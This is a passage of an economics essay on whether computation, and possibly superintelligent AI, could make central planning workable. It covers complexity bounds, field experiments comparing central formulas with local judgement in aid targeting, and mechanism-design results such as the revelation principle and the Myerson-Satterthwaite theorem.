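If the numbers of variables and constraints grow together, the work grows as *n* to the power 3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long, so one second becomes roughly a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer saves very little time, because the permitted error, ε, appears only inside a logarithm. Setting only prices and leaving the rest to firms doesn't avoid the problem, since nobody knew a quicker way to find the right prices than to find the whole plan.

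The thousand-year estimate doesn't prove that central planning can't work, because it is a guarantee about the methods of 2012, and better methods could lower it. If the exponent were 2.5 instead of 3.5, the same calculation would take about a year. Shalizi mentions results suggesting that computing time must grow at least in proportion to *n*, and at that rate the calculation would take 17 minutes. Faster machines would also help, though the 35 doublings in speed he cites would have taken about half a century at the old pace. He wrote in a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), that the difficulties are about scale and not principle. A superintelligence that was good at inventing algorithms could work on lowering the exponent, which matters most here.

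By the same arithmetic, if ten regions each planned a tenth of the economy on their own, the total work would fall by a factor of about 300. But regions share workers, materials and customers, so their separate plans would clash. Shalizi observes that a computer that split the problem this way, with each processor ignoring most of what the others did, would begin to look like an economy of firms. He is "tempted" to conclude that planning has a natural scale, but notes that this counts only the work of planning and leaves out its benefits.

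Some economists go further and say that markets reach good allocations which no centre could compute. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes this tradition. A result by Robert Axtell, cited by Shalizi, gives the claim some support. It says that people trading in pairs can get close to a set of balancing prices in a time that grows only as *n*², faster than any known central method, though where they end up depends on who trades first. But a centre that had all the facts could simulate those trades on its own machines. Hamilton and colleagues distinguish where information is held from where the computing is done. In an election, preferences are scattered but one commission counts them. A centre could also hold the information itself and spread out the computing, by running a copy of its system in every town.

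### Plans that come in lumps

The assumption that half the output needs half the inputs fails in real production. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much empty as full, and a steel mill has to be built before it can make its first ton. A planner can't find the best schedule by blending two others, because a schedule can't include half a flight. No known general method solves large problems of this kind quickly, and they are as hard as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

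AI has recently overturned part of the theory behind such claims. Whether a fast general method could exist is the question known as P versus NP, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, confirms that it was still open in December. A stronger conjecture has fallen. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. It held that any method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for formulas with *n* variables, where *c* is some fixed number above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a method in October which needs only about

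2<sup>O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>

steps. Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, among them the claim that finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network must take exponential time.

Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years never depended on the hypothesis, because linear programmes are in the easy class, P. The difficulty with lumps depends only on P and NP being different, which most experts still believe. But he also says in a footnote that if they differ, nobody can do drastically better on the hard problems than trying the possible answers one by one. That claim never followed from P and NP differing, and it is now false for 3-SAT.

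In practice the refutation changes little. The factor log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.84 for a trillion, without counting the constant hidden by the O notation. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the programs people already use. He also asks why anyone would still need a proof of P = NP, except to break codes.

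His question also weakens the case against planners, since hardness results describe the worst cases and most real schedules are easier. Electricity is the best example. The operators of American power grids collect offers from generators and bids from buyers for each place and hour, sometimes for each five minutes. According to Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a post on an economics blog, they feed these into a program that allows for lumps and decides which plants run. The schedule changes as conditions do. So a central computer already does Lange's job for one good, although it relies on plant owners to say what they would sell for.

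### The argument returns in 2026

Streetwise Professor brought up electricity in reply to Martin Sandbu, who had argued in the *Financial Times* that AI could at last make a planned economy feasible. In an extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), Sandbu says this will be so only if AI achieves at least some of what has been promised. He expects AI to do better than prices by "predicting who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost", as quoted by Streetwise Professor.

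Much of the scathing reply repeats Hayek's points about private and fast-changing knowledge. Its best new objection is that Sandbu's AI would learn from the prices people pay, but those transactions would stop if the AI decided how to use resources. The tin example suggests that this is about half right. Once the planner knows what cans and bearings are worth, it can calculate the price of tin without anyone trading it. If people still buy cans in shops, the planner can go on learning what cans are worth to them. But it would lose the evidence that comes from investors and firms betting on different ways of making things. A shadow price can't replace that evidence, because it reflects only the methods already in the plan.

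Henry Farrell and Shalizi had rejected the whole idea of an all-knowing planner a few months earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They think it is a mistake to treat large language models as developing minds. A model connects its users with the people who wrote its training texts, so, like markets and bureaucracies, it is a way of organizing relations between people. On this view, a ministry that planned with AI would still have a bureaucracy's failings. That is a sensible warning about any ministry, but it doesn't show what a superintelligence could compute, because Farrell and Shalizi dismiss superintelligence as 1990s science fiction. Their remark that language models only loosely approximate human reasoning also fits badly with Fortnow's observation, six months later, that AI models now find proofs themselves.

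*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), a simulation study published in June, compares a planner with two kinds of market in computer-generated economies of 150 sectors and ten regions. The planner receives data on demand, with an error of about 3 percent, and on how much each sector needs from the others. It calculates the output required and gives priority to essential goods. In the basic market, 140 firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. The second, the "meta-market", has smoother prices and larger reserves. A separate part of the program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, such as unmet need, inequality and corruption.

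The planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the meta-market. It beat both in all fifteen economies, however the eleven losses were weighted, and a search for conditions in which it would lose found none.

Fernández Salguero argues convincingly that these results don't show that planning is better. The program assigns 140 firms to 150 sectors at random and never lets them move, so about 150 × (149/150)<sup>140</sup>, or 59, sectors should have no firm. Fernández Salguero checked one economy and found 61. The planner, however, supplies every sector. It also receives an average of the hidden local information that Hayek thought a centre couldn't get, and the program always sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. Despite the title, the program doesn't test polycentric planning, in which several centres share authority, because its regions have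 no budgets and make no decisions.

The simulation does show that a computer can quickly add up the inputs a plan requires, since this took less than a hundredth of a second for a network of 2,600 sectors. But Shalizi had already called this part easy in his reply to Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who defends planning. It assumes that the planner has settled how much of everything to make and that each good has one fixed recipe. In Shalizi's version, the planner must also choose the quantities and the recipes, and so has to repeat the sum many times.

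Followers of Mises have looked for a proof that no computer could compute such a plan. Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026), in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, put the foundations of his theory into formal logic. They say later work will present a theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every possible economy and every target, whether some allocation reaches the target. They reason that an economy can be built to imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can predict what every program will do. They specify in a footnote that they mean to rule out only algorithms running on physical machines, not an omniscient planner such as a deity.

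A superintelligence would be such an algorithm, so the theorem would apply to it, but it would apply equally to any market that works by physical means. A centre also needs only a good plan for its own economy over the next few years, not a method that works for every imaginable economy.

### Different policies for different towns

A government's choices for its towns are usually simpler than a production plan. The usual argument for leaving them to the towns is the decentralization theorem, from the economist Wallace Oates's *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). Suppose that a service benefits only the people of the place that provides it, and that a central government could provide it no more cheaply than a local one. Then local governments that each provide what suits their own people will do at least as well as a central government that provides the same level everywhere, and better if the places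 differ. This result depends largely on the assumption that the central government treats all towns alike, but it could also treat them differently, as Walmart's head office did with its stores.

Suppose one town wants 2 hours of free tutoring a week for each pupil and another wants 6, and measure each town's loss by the square of the distance between what it gets and what it wants. If the centre gives both of them *u* hours, the total loss is

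(*u* − 2)² + (*u* − 6)² = 2(*u* − 4)² + 8.

The best uniform choice is 4 hours, which gives each town a loss of 4. Towns that know exactly what they want and choose for themselves lose nothing.

The centre could instead tailor, estimating what each town wants and giving it that. If its estimates are right on average, with an error variance (the average squared error) of σ², each town loses σ² on average. Tailoring therefore beats the uniform 4 hours if σ² is below 4, meaning a typical error of less than 2 hours. Towns also make mistakes about their own needs. If a town's error variance is τ², the centre does better than local decision only if σ² is below τ². A centre with σ² = 2.25 improves on uniform treatment but does worse than a town with τ² = 1.

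A centre can do better than this by allowing for the error in its estimates. It can start from the average of 4 and move a fraction 4/(4 + σ²) of the way towards its estimate for each town. The loss for each town is then 4σ²/(4 + σ²).

| Centre's error variance (σ²) | Loss per town if the centre follows its estimates | Loss per town if it moves part of the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
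| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.8 |

All the losses in the last column are below 4. A centre that knows how unreliable its information is has no reason to treat every place the same, however poor that information, unless people value equal treatment for its own sake or tailoring is expensive. But correcting for unreliability gives the centre no advantage over the towns, which can correct their own estimates in the same way if they know what other towns want. Which of them does better still depends on whether σ² is smaller than τ².

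Local governments face Oates's problem on a smaller scale. Suppose half the families in the first town want 1 hour and half want 3. A council that knows this perfectly but gives everyone 2 hours leaves each family with a loss of 1. A centre that sets the hours for each family separately does better than the council if its error variance is below 1, and a family that knows what it wants does better than both. Oates's theorem therefore supports leaving the choice to families, where they can choose separately, for the same reason that it supports leaving it to towns.

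Using both estimates would be better still. If the centre's errors (variance σ²) and the town's (variance τ²) are unrelated, the best weighted average of the two estimates has an error variance of σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²), which is smaller than either σ² or τ². With σ² = 0.25 and τ² = 1 it is 0.2, so even a centre whose error variance is a quarter of the town's would gain by using the town's estimate. The town could make the better decision if the centre shared its estimate, and the centre could do so if the town reported its own honestly.

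## Field experiments comparing central data with local judgement

In the tutoring example, the centre makes better choices than the towns only if its estimates contain less error than theirs. Economists have measured errors of this kind in several poorer countries, where governments and charities have few records to help them choose who gets a grant or service. They compared the choices of local people with those of a central formula, and checked both against a careful survey or against what happened next. The experiments, which ran between 2008 and 2023, can show which local advantages shrink as the centre's data improve. They used statistical methods far weaker than the AI of 2026, so they don't establish how much a superintelligence would know.

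### Which neighbour would use the money well

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, studied whether people can tell which of their neighbours would profit most from a grant. They worked with 1,345 owners of very small businesses, such as tailors' workshops, food stalls and groceries, in Amravati, a city of about 550,000 people in the Indian state of Maharashtra. They put the owners into groups of about five who lived close together. Each owner sat behind a screen and ranked the group's members by how much a $100 grant would raise their monthly profits. Short videos explained that the ranking was about the increase in profits, because a shop that already makes good profits may gain little from extra cash.

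The researchers then gave grants to a third of the owners, chosen by lottery, and compared winners with losers whom the neighbours had ranked alike. On average, the grant raised monthly profits by 9.4 percent of its value, or a little over $9. For owners in the top third of the neighbours' rankings, the gain was between 24 and 30 percent a month. Among the other two thirds, there was no detectable difference between the profits of winners and losers. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, later reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error affecting one of the main tables.

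A central office with a good questionnaire might have found the same people. In the paper's 2020 version, Hussam and colleagues built a statistical model from data they recorded before the grants, including each owner's age, education, line of business, income, assets and profits. They then picked out the third of owners with the highest predicted gains. The table gives the monthly return on the grant, measured by the rise in household income, for three ways of picking that top third.

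| How the top third is picked | Monthly return on the grant |
|---|---|
| Statistical model | 13.6 percent |
| Neighbours' rankings | 30 percent |
| Both together | 38 percent |

The neighbours did better than the model by this measure, but the model did better when the researchers looked at business profits instead of household income. Hussam and colleagues judged the two about equally informative. Using both sources to pick people beat using the model alone on almost every measure, much as the weighted average of the centre's and the town's estimates beats either one. The comparison favours the model, because it learned from the results of the grants, while the neighbours made their predictions beforehand. A real agency would have to run its own experiment to build such a model.

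The model lacked whatever the neighbours had noticed that no questionnaire covered. When Hussam and colleagues added psychological questions, for example about optimism and persistence, the neighbours' rankings stayed just as useful. Members of a group visited each other often and knew one another well enough to predict, better than chance, who would remember more digits in a memory test.

When they made their predictions about the grant, nothing depended on their answers. For some other questions about income, assets and profits, the researchers told half the groups that the people ranked highest would have a better chance of winning. Those groups' rankings were about a third less accurate, and people favoured relatives and close friends. Paying for truthful answers largely corrected this, though whether a government could do the same is a question about incentives.

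### Which staff to watch

In 2014 the government of Paraguay bought GPS phones for its agricultural advisers, who spend most of their time driving out to visit farmers, so that supervisors could see where they were. The ministry couldn't afford phones for everyone, so it needed to know which advisers would work harder if monitored. In *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021) asked supervisors of the larger local offices to name the half of their staff who should get phones first. They then assigned the phones at random regardless of these choices, so they could measure the effect on both the advisers the supervisors had picked and those they had passed over.

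The researchers telephoned farmers to ask about visits from their advisers. Without the phones, 27 percent of farmers had seen their adviser in the past week, and the phones raised that share by about 6 percentage points. Among the advisers whom supervisors had picked, the rise was 15 points. Among the others, the share fell by about 4 points, which could be chance.

The supervisors therefore knew something useful, and Dal Bó and colleagues tried to reconstruct it from the advisers' age, sex, marital status, political party, distance from their farmers, memory and personality. These traits explained only a small part of the supervisors' choices, and most of the advantage came from things the researchers had not recorded. This is very close to what Hayek meant by local knowledge, except that the people who had it were middle managers in a ministry.

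How much that knowledge is worth depends on the scale of the programme. If the ministry gives phones to a share *m* of advisers at random, and a phone raises the share of farmers visited by β points on average, the total gain is

*m* × β.

With β = 6.4 and phones for three quarters of the advisers, that comes to 4.8 points. If supervisors choose the same number of people, the estimated gain is 7.7 points. But when nobody or everybody gets a phone, supervisors have no choice to make, so their knowledge adds nothing. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that it adds most when about half the advisers get one. They also estimate that some advisers visit fewer farmers when tracked, so the ministry would do best to leave some advisers without phones even if the phones were free.

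Then they asked how well the ministry could do without the supervisors, using its own information in different ways. A ministry that knew only how far each adviser had to travel, and gave phones to those with the longest journeys, would do better than a random draw but worse than the supervisors. A ministry that recorded all the traits above, and had past performance for some of the staff, could predict who visited the fewest farmers and give phones to them. That rule matched or beat the supervisors at almost every scale. The ministry did best when it first ran a small experiment to learn which kinds of adviser respond to a phone.

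| Who chooses | Advisers with phones | Estimated rise in farmers visited each week |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random draw) | 75 percent | 4.8 points |
| Supervisors | 75 percent | 7.7 points |
| Ministry, after an experiment | 70 percent | 9.0 points |

The margin between the last two rows is small and probably favours the ministry too much. The main analysis covers only 94 advisers in 33 offices, and Dal Bó and colleagues used the same people to find the ministry's rule and to test it. They acknowledge that a real ministry would learn its rule from a small pilot and would estimate it less accurately. Even so, the information was ordinary, and most employers could collect it.

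The supervisors also used their knowledge imperfectly. Advisers who did worse on the memory test responded more to the phones, but supervisors weren't clearly more likely to choose them. Nearly all the supervisors belonged to the governing party, and they were less likely to choose fellow members. That may have been favouritism, though the phones also seemed to have less effect on those advisers. A ministry that used both the experiment and the supervisors' judgement would presumably have done better than one that used only one of them.

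The ministry's advantage in this exercise came from trying the phones on some people and observing the results, rather than from collecting what the supervisors knew. This is closer to Brandeis's method than to a statistical office's.

### Aid by phone record

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government of Togo wanted to get cash to poor people quickly but had no comprehensive register of households. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, tested whether machine learning on mobile phone records could fill the gap. According to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed and cost-effectiveness of social protection*, they combined the phone records with surveys and satellite images. The aim was to find the poorest 10 percent of households in the 100 poorest cantons, which are small districts,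 and share out $4 million from the charity GiveDirectly. (J-PAL is a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes.)

A 2021 version of the paper reports that this method wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the government's other options, which would have chosen people by where they lived. It left out 9 to 35 percent more than methods that need a full register of households, but that comparison was hypothetical because no such register existed. The experiment therefore compared central methods that used different amounts of data, and didn't test any of them against the judgement of neighbours.

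Some of the same researchers have since done so. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, worked with GiveDirectly on a programme that gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in the Cox's Bazar district of Bangladesh in 2023. They compared three ways of finding the poorest households:

- The phone method used 1,578 statistics about each number, such as how often its owner called, how many people they spoke to and which towers the phone used. A model combined many small decision trees to predict how much the household consumed per person.
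- The community method brought together 12 to 25 residents of a neighbourhood, from all walks of life, to agree on its poorest fifth.
- The asset formula predicted consumption from 45 facts that a surveyor could check at the door, such as the material of the roof and the number of rooms.

The researchers judged all three against a detailed consumption survey of about 5,000 households. The asset formula was the most accurate by a wide margin, followed by the phone method and then the residents. A centre that never visited the neighbourhood therefore identified the households with the lowest consumption better than the people who lived there. Households without a phone can't appear in phone records, but 94 percent of the surveyed households gave a number that did.

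The best method depended on cost as well as accuracy, because somebody has to visit every house to apply the asset formula. When a programme's budget is small relative to the number of households it has to screen, those visits use up money that could have gone to the poor. Using data from Togo and a World Bank database of programme budgets, Aiken and colleagues estimate that the phone method would do the most good in up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes. The best method also changed with scale in Paraguay, but for a reason other than cost.

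Cheaper data collection would change this calculation again. The 2023 programme still needed a survey to train its phone model, because phone records can't be used to estimate poverty until somebody links them to household consumption. A more capable AI might infer more from the same records, but it would also need something to check its guesses against.

### People who overrule the algorithm

Another test of local judgement is to give people an algorithm's advice and see whether they improve on it. Bail hearings in the United States allow such a test. A judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial, and in some places an algorithm uses the defendant's record to recommend a decision. The judge also meets the defendant, and so may have information that the algorithm lacks.

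Judges' decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods to get around this. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but the better judges seem to have used relevant information the algorithm lacked and to have overreacted less to striking events.

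These figures are shares of judges, not overrides, so they don't show how many individual decisions improved. They do make it hard to defend local judgement in general, since letting every judge overrule the algorithm would mostly add mistakes, though forbidding all overrides would lose what the best tenth knew. Similarly, the assistants in the support-desk experiments did little for the strongest agents.

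It would then help to identify the people with real knowledge in advance. Hussam and colleagues tried this in Amravati by asking each group which of its members would give the most accurate rankings. The people named by most of their group were about 40 percent more accurate than the others, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. A centre with good records could do this more systematically by tracking who beats its predictions and leaving more decisions to them. This would still use local knowledge, but the centre would set the terms for using it.

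### Poor by whose measure

Everyone involved in Paraguay could agree that advisers should visit farmers, but it is much harder to agree on who is poor. Indonesia's national cash programme paid about $10 a month to some 19 million households in hard times. The World Bank estimated that 45 percent of the money in 2005–06 went to people who weren't poor, and that 47 percent of the poor got nothing. People protested about the lists of recipients, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

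Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the Indonesian government to compare ways of drawing up lists of families to receive aid. In late 2008 and early 2009 they ran a small programme in 640 neighbourhoods of about 54 households each, across three provinces. Families on the list received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. The researchers fixed the number of families to be listed in each neighbourhood in advance and randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of three methods for choosing them.

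In about a third of the neighbourhoods, officials went from door to door and recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its walls and roof, whether it had a motorbike and how much schooling its head had. A formula with different weights for each district used these facts to predict the household's consumption. On average, the formulas explained 48 percent of the variation in consumption.

In another third, the villagers decided. A facilitator hung a string across the room, marked one end as the poorest, and held up cards with the names of two households. The villagers said which was better off, and went on comparing until every card was on the string. This took 1.7 hours on average. The remaining neighbourhoods used a hybrid: the villagers ranked every household, and officials then applied the formula to those at the bottom.

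Alatas and colleagues had surveyed what a sample of households consumed shortly before, and they counted a family as poor if it lived on less than about $2 a day per person, adjusted for local prices. The formula misclassified 30 percent of households, while the villagers and the hybrid each misclassified roughly 33 percent. The formula's lead would have been about 6 percentage points if officials had been free to use its predictions, rather than fixed quotas, to decide how many families in each place were poor.

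The villagers' extra mistakes were mostly about families close to the poverty line. The villagers identified the very poorest at least as well as the formula did. In a simulation of a larger programme, the two methods did not differ significantly in how far they reduced poverty. The meetings cost $65 per village to run, against $146 for the formula.

The villagers were much happier with their own lists. The comment boxes received about 60 percent fewer complaints, and about 94 percent of neighbourhood heads called the method appropriate, against 57 percent where officials used the formula. The researchers had worried that village leaders would favour their own families, but leaders and their relatives were less likely to be on the villagers' lists than on the formula's. The villagers' lists were equally accurate whether the whole neighbourhood or only a few leaders took part.

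The researchers compared each method's list with people's own judgements as well as with consumption. They had asked people privately to rank some of their neighbours and to place their own household on a ladder from poorest to richest. A score of 1 means two lists are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Who counts as poor | Formula's score | Villagers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Households that consume least per person | 0.45 | 0.39 |
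| Households that neighbours privately rank lowest | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Households that the neighbourhood head ranks lowest | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Households that place themselves lowest | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The formula did better than the meetings in the first row and worse in the other three. The meetings unsurprisingly agreed with the villagers' private rankings, since the same people produced both. The last row is a better test because each household judged only itself.

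The evidence is mostly against the explanation that villagers don't know what their neighbours consume. The villagers' private rankings contained information about consumption that the formula's 49 facts had missed. The meetings placed the first few households at least as accurately as the formula did, but became less accurate as the ranking went on, so tiredness probably explains part of the gap.

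The better explanation is that the villagers judged poverty by more than consumption per person. Among families with the same consumption per person, they ranked widows' families as poorer and large households as richer, perhaps because members of a large household can share costs. They counted families with well-connected relatives as better off, presumably because those families could get help in a crisis. In private rankings, they placed families with a sick or disabled member lower. These adjustments are sensible, and different kinds of villagers largely agreed on them. Meetings held when more women could attend produced much the same lists.

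Aiken and colleagues found a similar pattern in Bangladesh fifteen years later. Residents were more likely than the phone method to select widows and widowers, while the phone method and the asset formula favoured households that spent a larger share of their money on food. The study's ranking of the three methods therefore holds only for consumption.

A superintelligence that knew exactly what every Indonesian household consumed would make no mistakes by the government's measure, compared with an error rate of 30 percent. But in the survey, ranking households by consumption had a correlation of only 0.26 with how people ranked themselves, while their neighbours' rankings had a correlation of 0.45. Perfect measurement would raise the 0.26 somewhat, because consumption surveys contain errors, but it's unlikely to close the gap if people also take widowhood and family connections into account.

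The superintelligence could also learn to predict the villagers' rankings instead of their consumption. The rankings follow fairly regular patterns, so it might do this very well, and it wouldn't tire. But somebody would first have to decide to use the villagers' idea of poverty, and that choice can't be made from consumption data. Even a perfect copy of the villagers' list might not please them as much as making their own. Satisfaction was just as high where only a few leaders had met, and it didn't depend on how closely the list matched the formula's. Alatas and colleagues take this as a sign that people cared about knowing their own community had chosen, although villagers also disputed fewer of the names on the community's list. None of these experiments tested a central list identical to the local one.

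The hybrid combined the two sources badly. It used the formula to overrule the villagers rather than to add to what they knew. It made as many mistakes as the villagers did, ordinary households were hardly more satisfied with it than with the formula, and it was the most expensive of the three methods. In Amravati, the model instead used the neighbours' rankings as additional evidence, and its predictions improved.

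Better data can sometimes settle what looks like a dispute about aims. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) finds that targeting the people most at risk almost always does worse than targeting the people a programme would help most, even if the estimates of who benefits are biased. This holds even when the policymaker cares much more about people at high risk. An agency that gives priority to the worst cases could learn from such evidence that this serves its own aim badly.

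The evidence can't determine what the grants should aim to do. In Amravati, the owners whom neighbours ranked in the top third already had businesses about a third larger than those in the bottom third, and their profits were about 50% higher. Hussam and colleagues suspect that some neighbours, once they knew that grants were at stake, may have tried to steer the money towards poorer members of their groups, which the researchers would have counted as a mistake.

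## Honest reports, binding promises and the effort to learn

The neighbours in Amravati ranked one another less accurately once grants depended on their answers. A centre that asks people what they need will often have the same problem. Suppose a health ministry supplies vaccine to clinics, half of which need 4 units a week and half 8. Only the clinic itself knows how much it needs. It loses 3 for each unit it lacks and gains 1 for each spare unit it holds in reserve. If the ministry fills every order free of charge, every clinic orders 8, because a clinic that needs 4 gains 4 from the spare units. The ministry then can't tell from the orders which clinics need 8.

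At a charge of 2 per unit, each clinic does best by ordering what it needs. A clinic that needs 4 and orders 8 pays 8 more for spare units worth 4, so it loses 4 by exaggerating. A clinic that needs 8 and orders 4 saves 8 but loses 12 from the shortage, so it also ends up 4 worse off. Any charge between 1 and 3 would work.

If the ministry fills every order, clinics that order 8 units must pay at least 4 more than clinics that order 4, or those with low needs will exaggerate. The clinics with the most patients therefore pay the most, even if the ministry gives the money back in equal shares. A ministry that finds this unfair can't avoid it with more calculation, because the spare units are worth 4 to a clinic that lies about its needs.

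### The revelation principle

In the 1970s, economists worked out how much a centre can achieve by asking people what they know. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) traces this work to Hayek's 1945 essay, which treated economic institutions as ways of communicating scattered information. Leonid Hurwicz added in 1972 that people share what they know only if they have a reason to.

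The main result, the revelation principle, applies to any arrangement for reaching decisions, such as a market, a federation or a round of haggling, in which each participant does what is best for themselves given what the others do. Under the principle's assumptions, a single trustworthy mediator could bring about the same outcome. Everyone would tell the mediator in confidence what they know, the mediator would tell each of them what to do, and nobody would gain by lying or disobeying.

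In the proof, the mediator takes each person's honest report, works out what that person would have said and done in the original arrangement, including any lies, and carries out the result. Nobody has a reason to lie to the mediator, because the mediator already tells whatever lies would benefit them most.

Myerson gives an example with one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each trader's two possible values are equally likely, and each trader knows only their own value. Suppose the mediator asks for both values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between them. A seller who values the object at $0 and says so sells at $10 or $50, an average of $30. If she claims $80, she sells only half the time, but at $90, so she expects $45. She therefore lies, and the object sells for $90 whenever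 the buyer values it at $100. The mediator could get the same outcome by announcing that rule at the start and ignoring the seller's report, and the seller would then have no reason to lie.

This is a stronger reply to Hayek than Lange's computer, because it covers facts that people would rather keep private. If the assumptions hold, dispersed knowledge does not by itself justify local decisions.

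One assumption is that communication is free, so people can report everything relevant. A superintelligence could come closer to this than any ministry by recording what people do and asking good questions, but it would still miss tacit knowledge that leaves no trace. Another assumption is unlimited computing, since the mediator has to simulate everybody's strategy. A superintelligence would supply much of that computing, but it would also have to know what people believe about one another.

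The principle also assumes commitment, the ability to bind oneself credibly to a rule, which intelligence doesn't provide. In the vaccine example, a clinic that needs 4 loses 4 by ordering 8. If it suspects that the ministry will respond to an honest order by cutting its next budget by more than 4, it will exaggerate despite the charge. The principle doesn't guarantee that people will settle on honesty either. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, one set of rules often allows several stable patterns of behaviour, some of them bad, and economists had to develop a further theory to find rules that allow no bad patterns.

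### One buyer, one seller

In Myerson's example, a fixed price of $90 misses a worthwhile sale a quarter of the time, when the object is worth $0 to the seller and $20 to the buyer. A mediator who acts on the traders' reports of their values can cut this to a twelfth. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer $100, both are keen and the mediator always arranges a sale at $50. If only one is keen, the mediator sets a price that gives that trader a $20 profit, but blocks the sale one time in six. The mediator blocks these sales because a keen trader would otherwise pretend to be reluctant. Myerson shows that no plan that induces honest reports does better if nobody trades at an expected loss.

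Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a general version. One seller and one buyer bargain over a single object. Each knows only their own value for it, and neither value is a clue to the other. Each value can fall anywhere in a range, and the two ranges overlap. Then no arrangement can meet all these conditions:

- The object always goes to whoever values it more.
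- Nobody has to take part if they expect to lose by it.
- No outsider adds money.

Because of the revelation principle, the theorem covers every set of rules anyone could invent, so it limits a superintelligence as much as it limits a human.

Suppose the buyer's and the seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If a sale happened whenever the buyer's value was higher, the average gain would be 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that an outsider would have to pay a subsidy of 1/6 to bring this about. Without a subsidy, the best arrangement allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This still captures 84 percent of the possible gains, since the lost sales are the least valuable ones. A fixed price of 1/2, which either side may refuse, captures 75 percent. In this example, the best possible mediator adds only 9 percentage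 points to what a fixed price achieves.

*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* recounts that economists have shown the loss disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The theorem therefore matters most for things with few substitutes, such as the last farm on a railway's route or a reservoir that two towns share.

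Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier scheme that needs no outside money and under which a good is sold exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, but some people can expect to lose by taking part. A government, unlike a private mediator, can force them to take part, so the theorem limits it only to the extent that it lets people refuse. The theorem may also fail if how much one person values the good is a clue to how much the other does, a point that the textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* credits to McAfee and Philip Reny. A superintelligence would be very good at finding such clues.

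### Watching instead of asking

The theorem applies only while the values stay private. A centre that could observe them would know which sales were worthwhile and would not need anyone to report them honestly. To learn the lowest price a farming family would accept for its land, the centre might need the family's bank records, searches for other farms and conversations at dinner.

The family would lose bargaining power as well as privacy. In the best plan for Myerson's traders, a keen seller expects a profit of about $33, because the mediator must reward her for not pretending to be reluctant. If the mediator already knows that she would take anything above $0, it doesn't need to leave her that profit. People's secrets block some good trades, but they also protect people from depending on the goodwill of whoever sets the price.

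Surveillance could help a planner more with effort than with trade. In another of Myerson's examples, a project costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds half the time, while one who abuses the position succeeds a quarter of the time but takes private benefits worth 30. If the manager has no money to stake, only a bonus of at least 120 for success makes diligence worthwhile. The bonus costs 60 on average, but the project earns an average of only 20 beyond its cost, so the public loses 40. An owner who can stake at least 40 of her own money removes the loss.

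Socialism does better in Myerson's example if the hidden fact is the manager's competence and not his effort. An incompetent manager has no reason to pretend to be competent if the state pays him only for his time, whereas competition among investors leaves profits that he would lie to get. Myerson concludes that collective ownership can make honest reports easier to get and hard work harder to get. A centre that could see everything its managers did could pay them ordinary wages and still expect them to work hard, so surveillance would help socialism with its main weakness in this argument.

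### The puzzle of selective intervention

A centre that knew all this might not need to run everything. It could leave each town's choices as they would have been and step in only where it could improve on them. It would then do at least as well as local decision, and sometimes better. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, discusses the same puzzle about firms. If a company can buy its supplier, let it carry on as before and intervene only when that pays, then every merger is an improvement and one giant firm should produce everything. No such firm exists, so something must be wrong with the argument.

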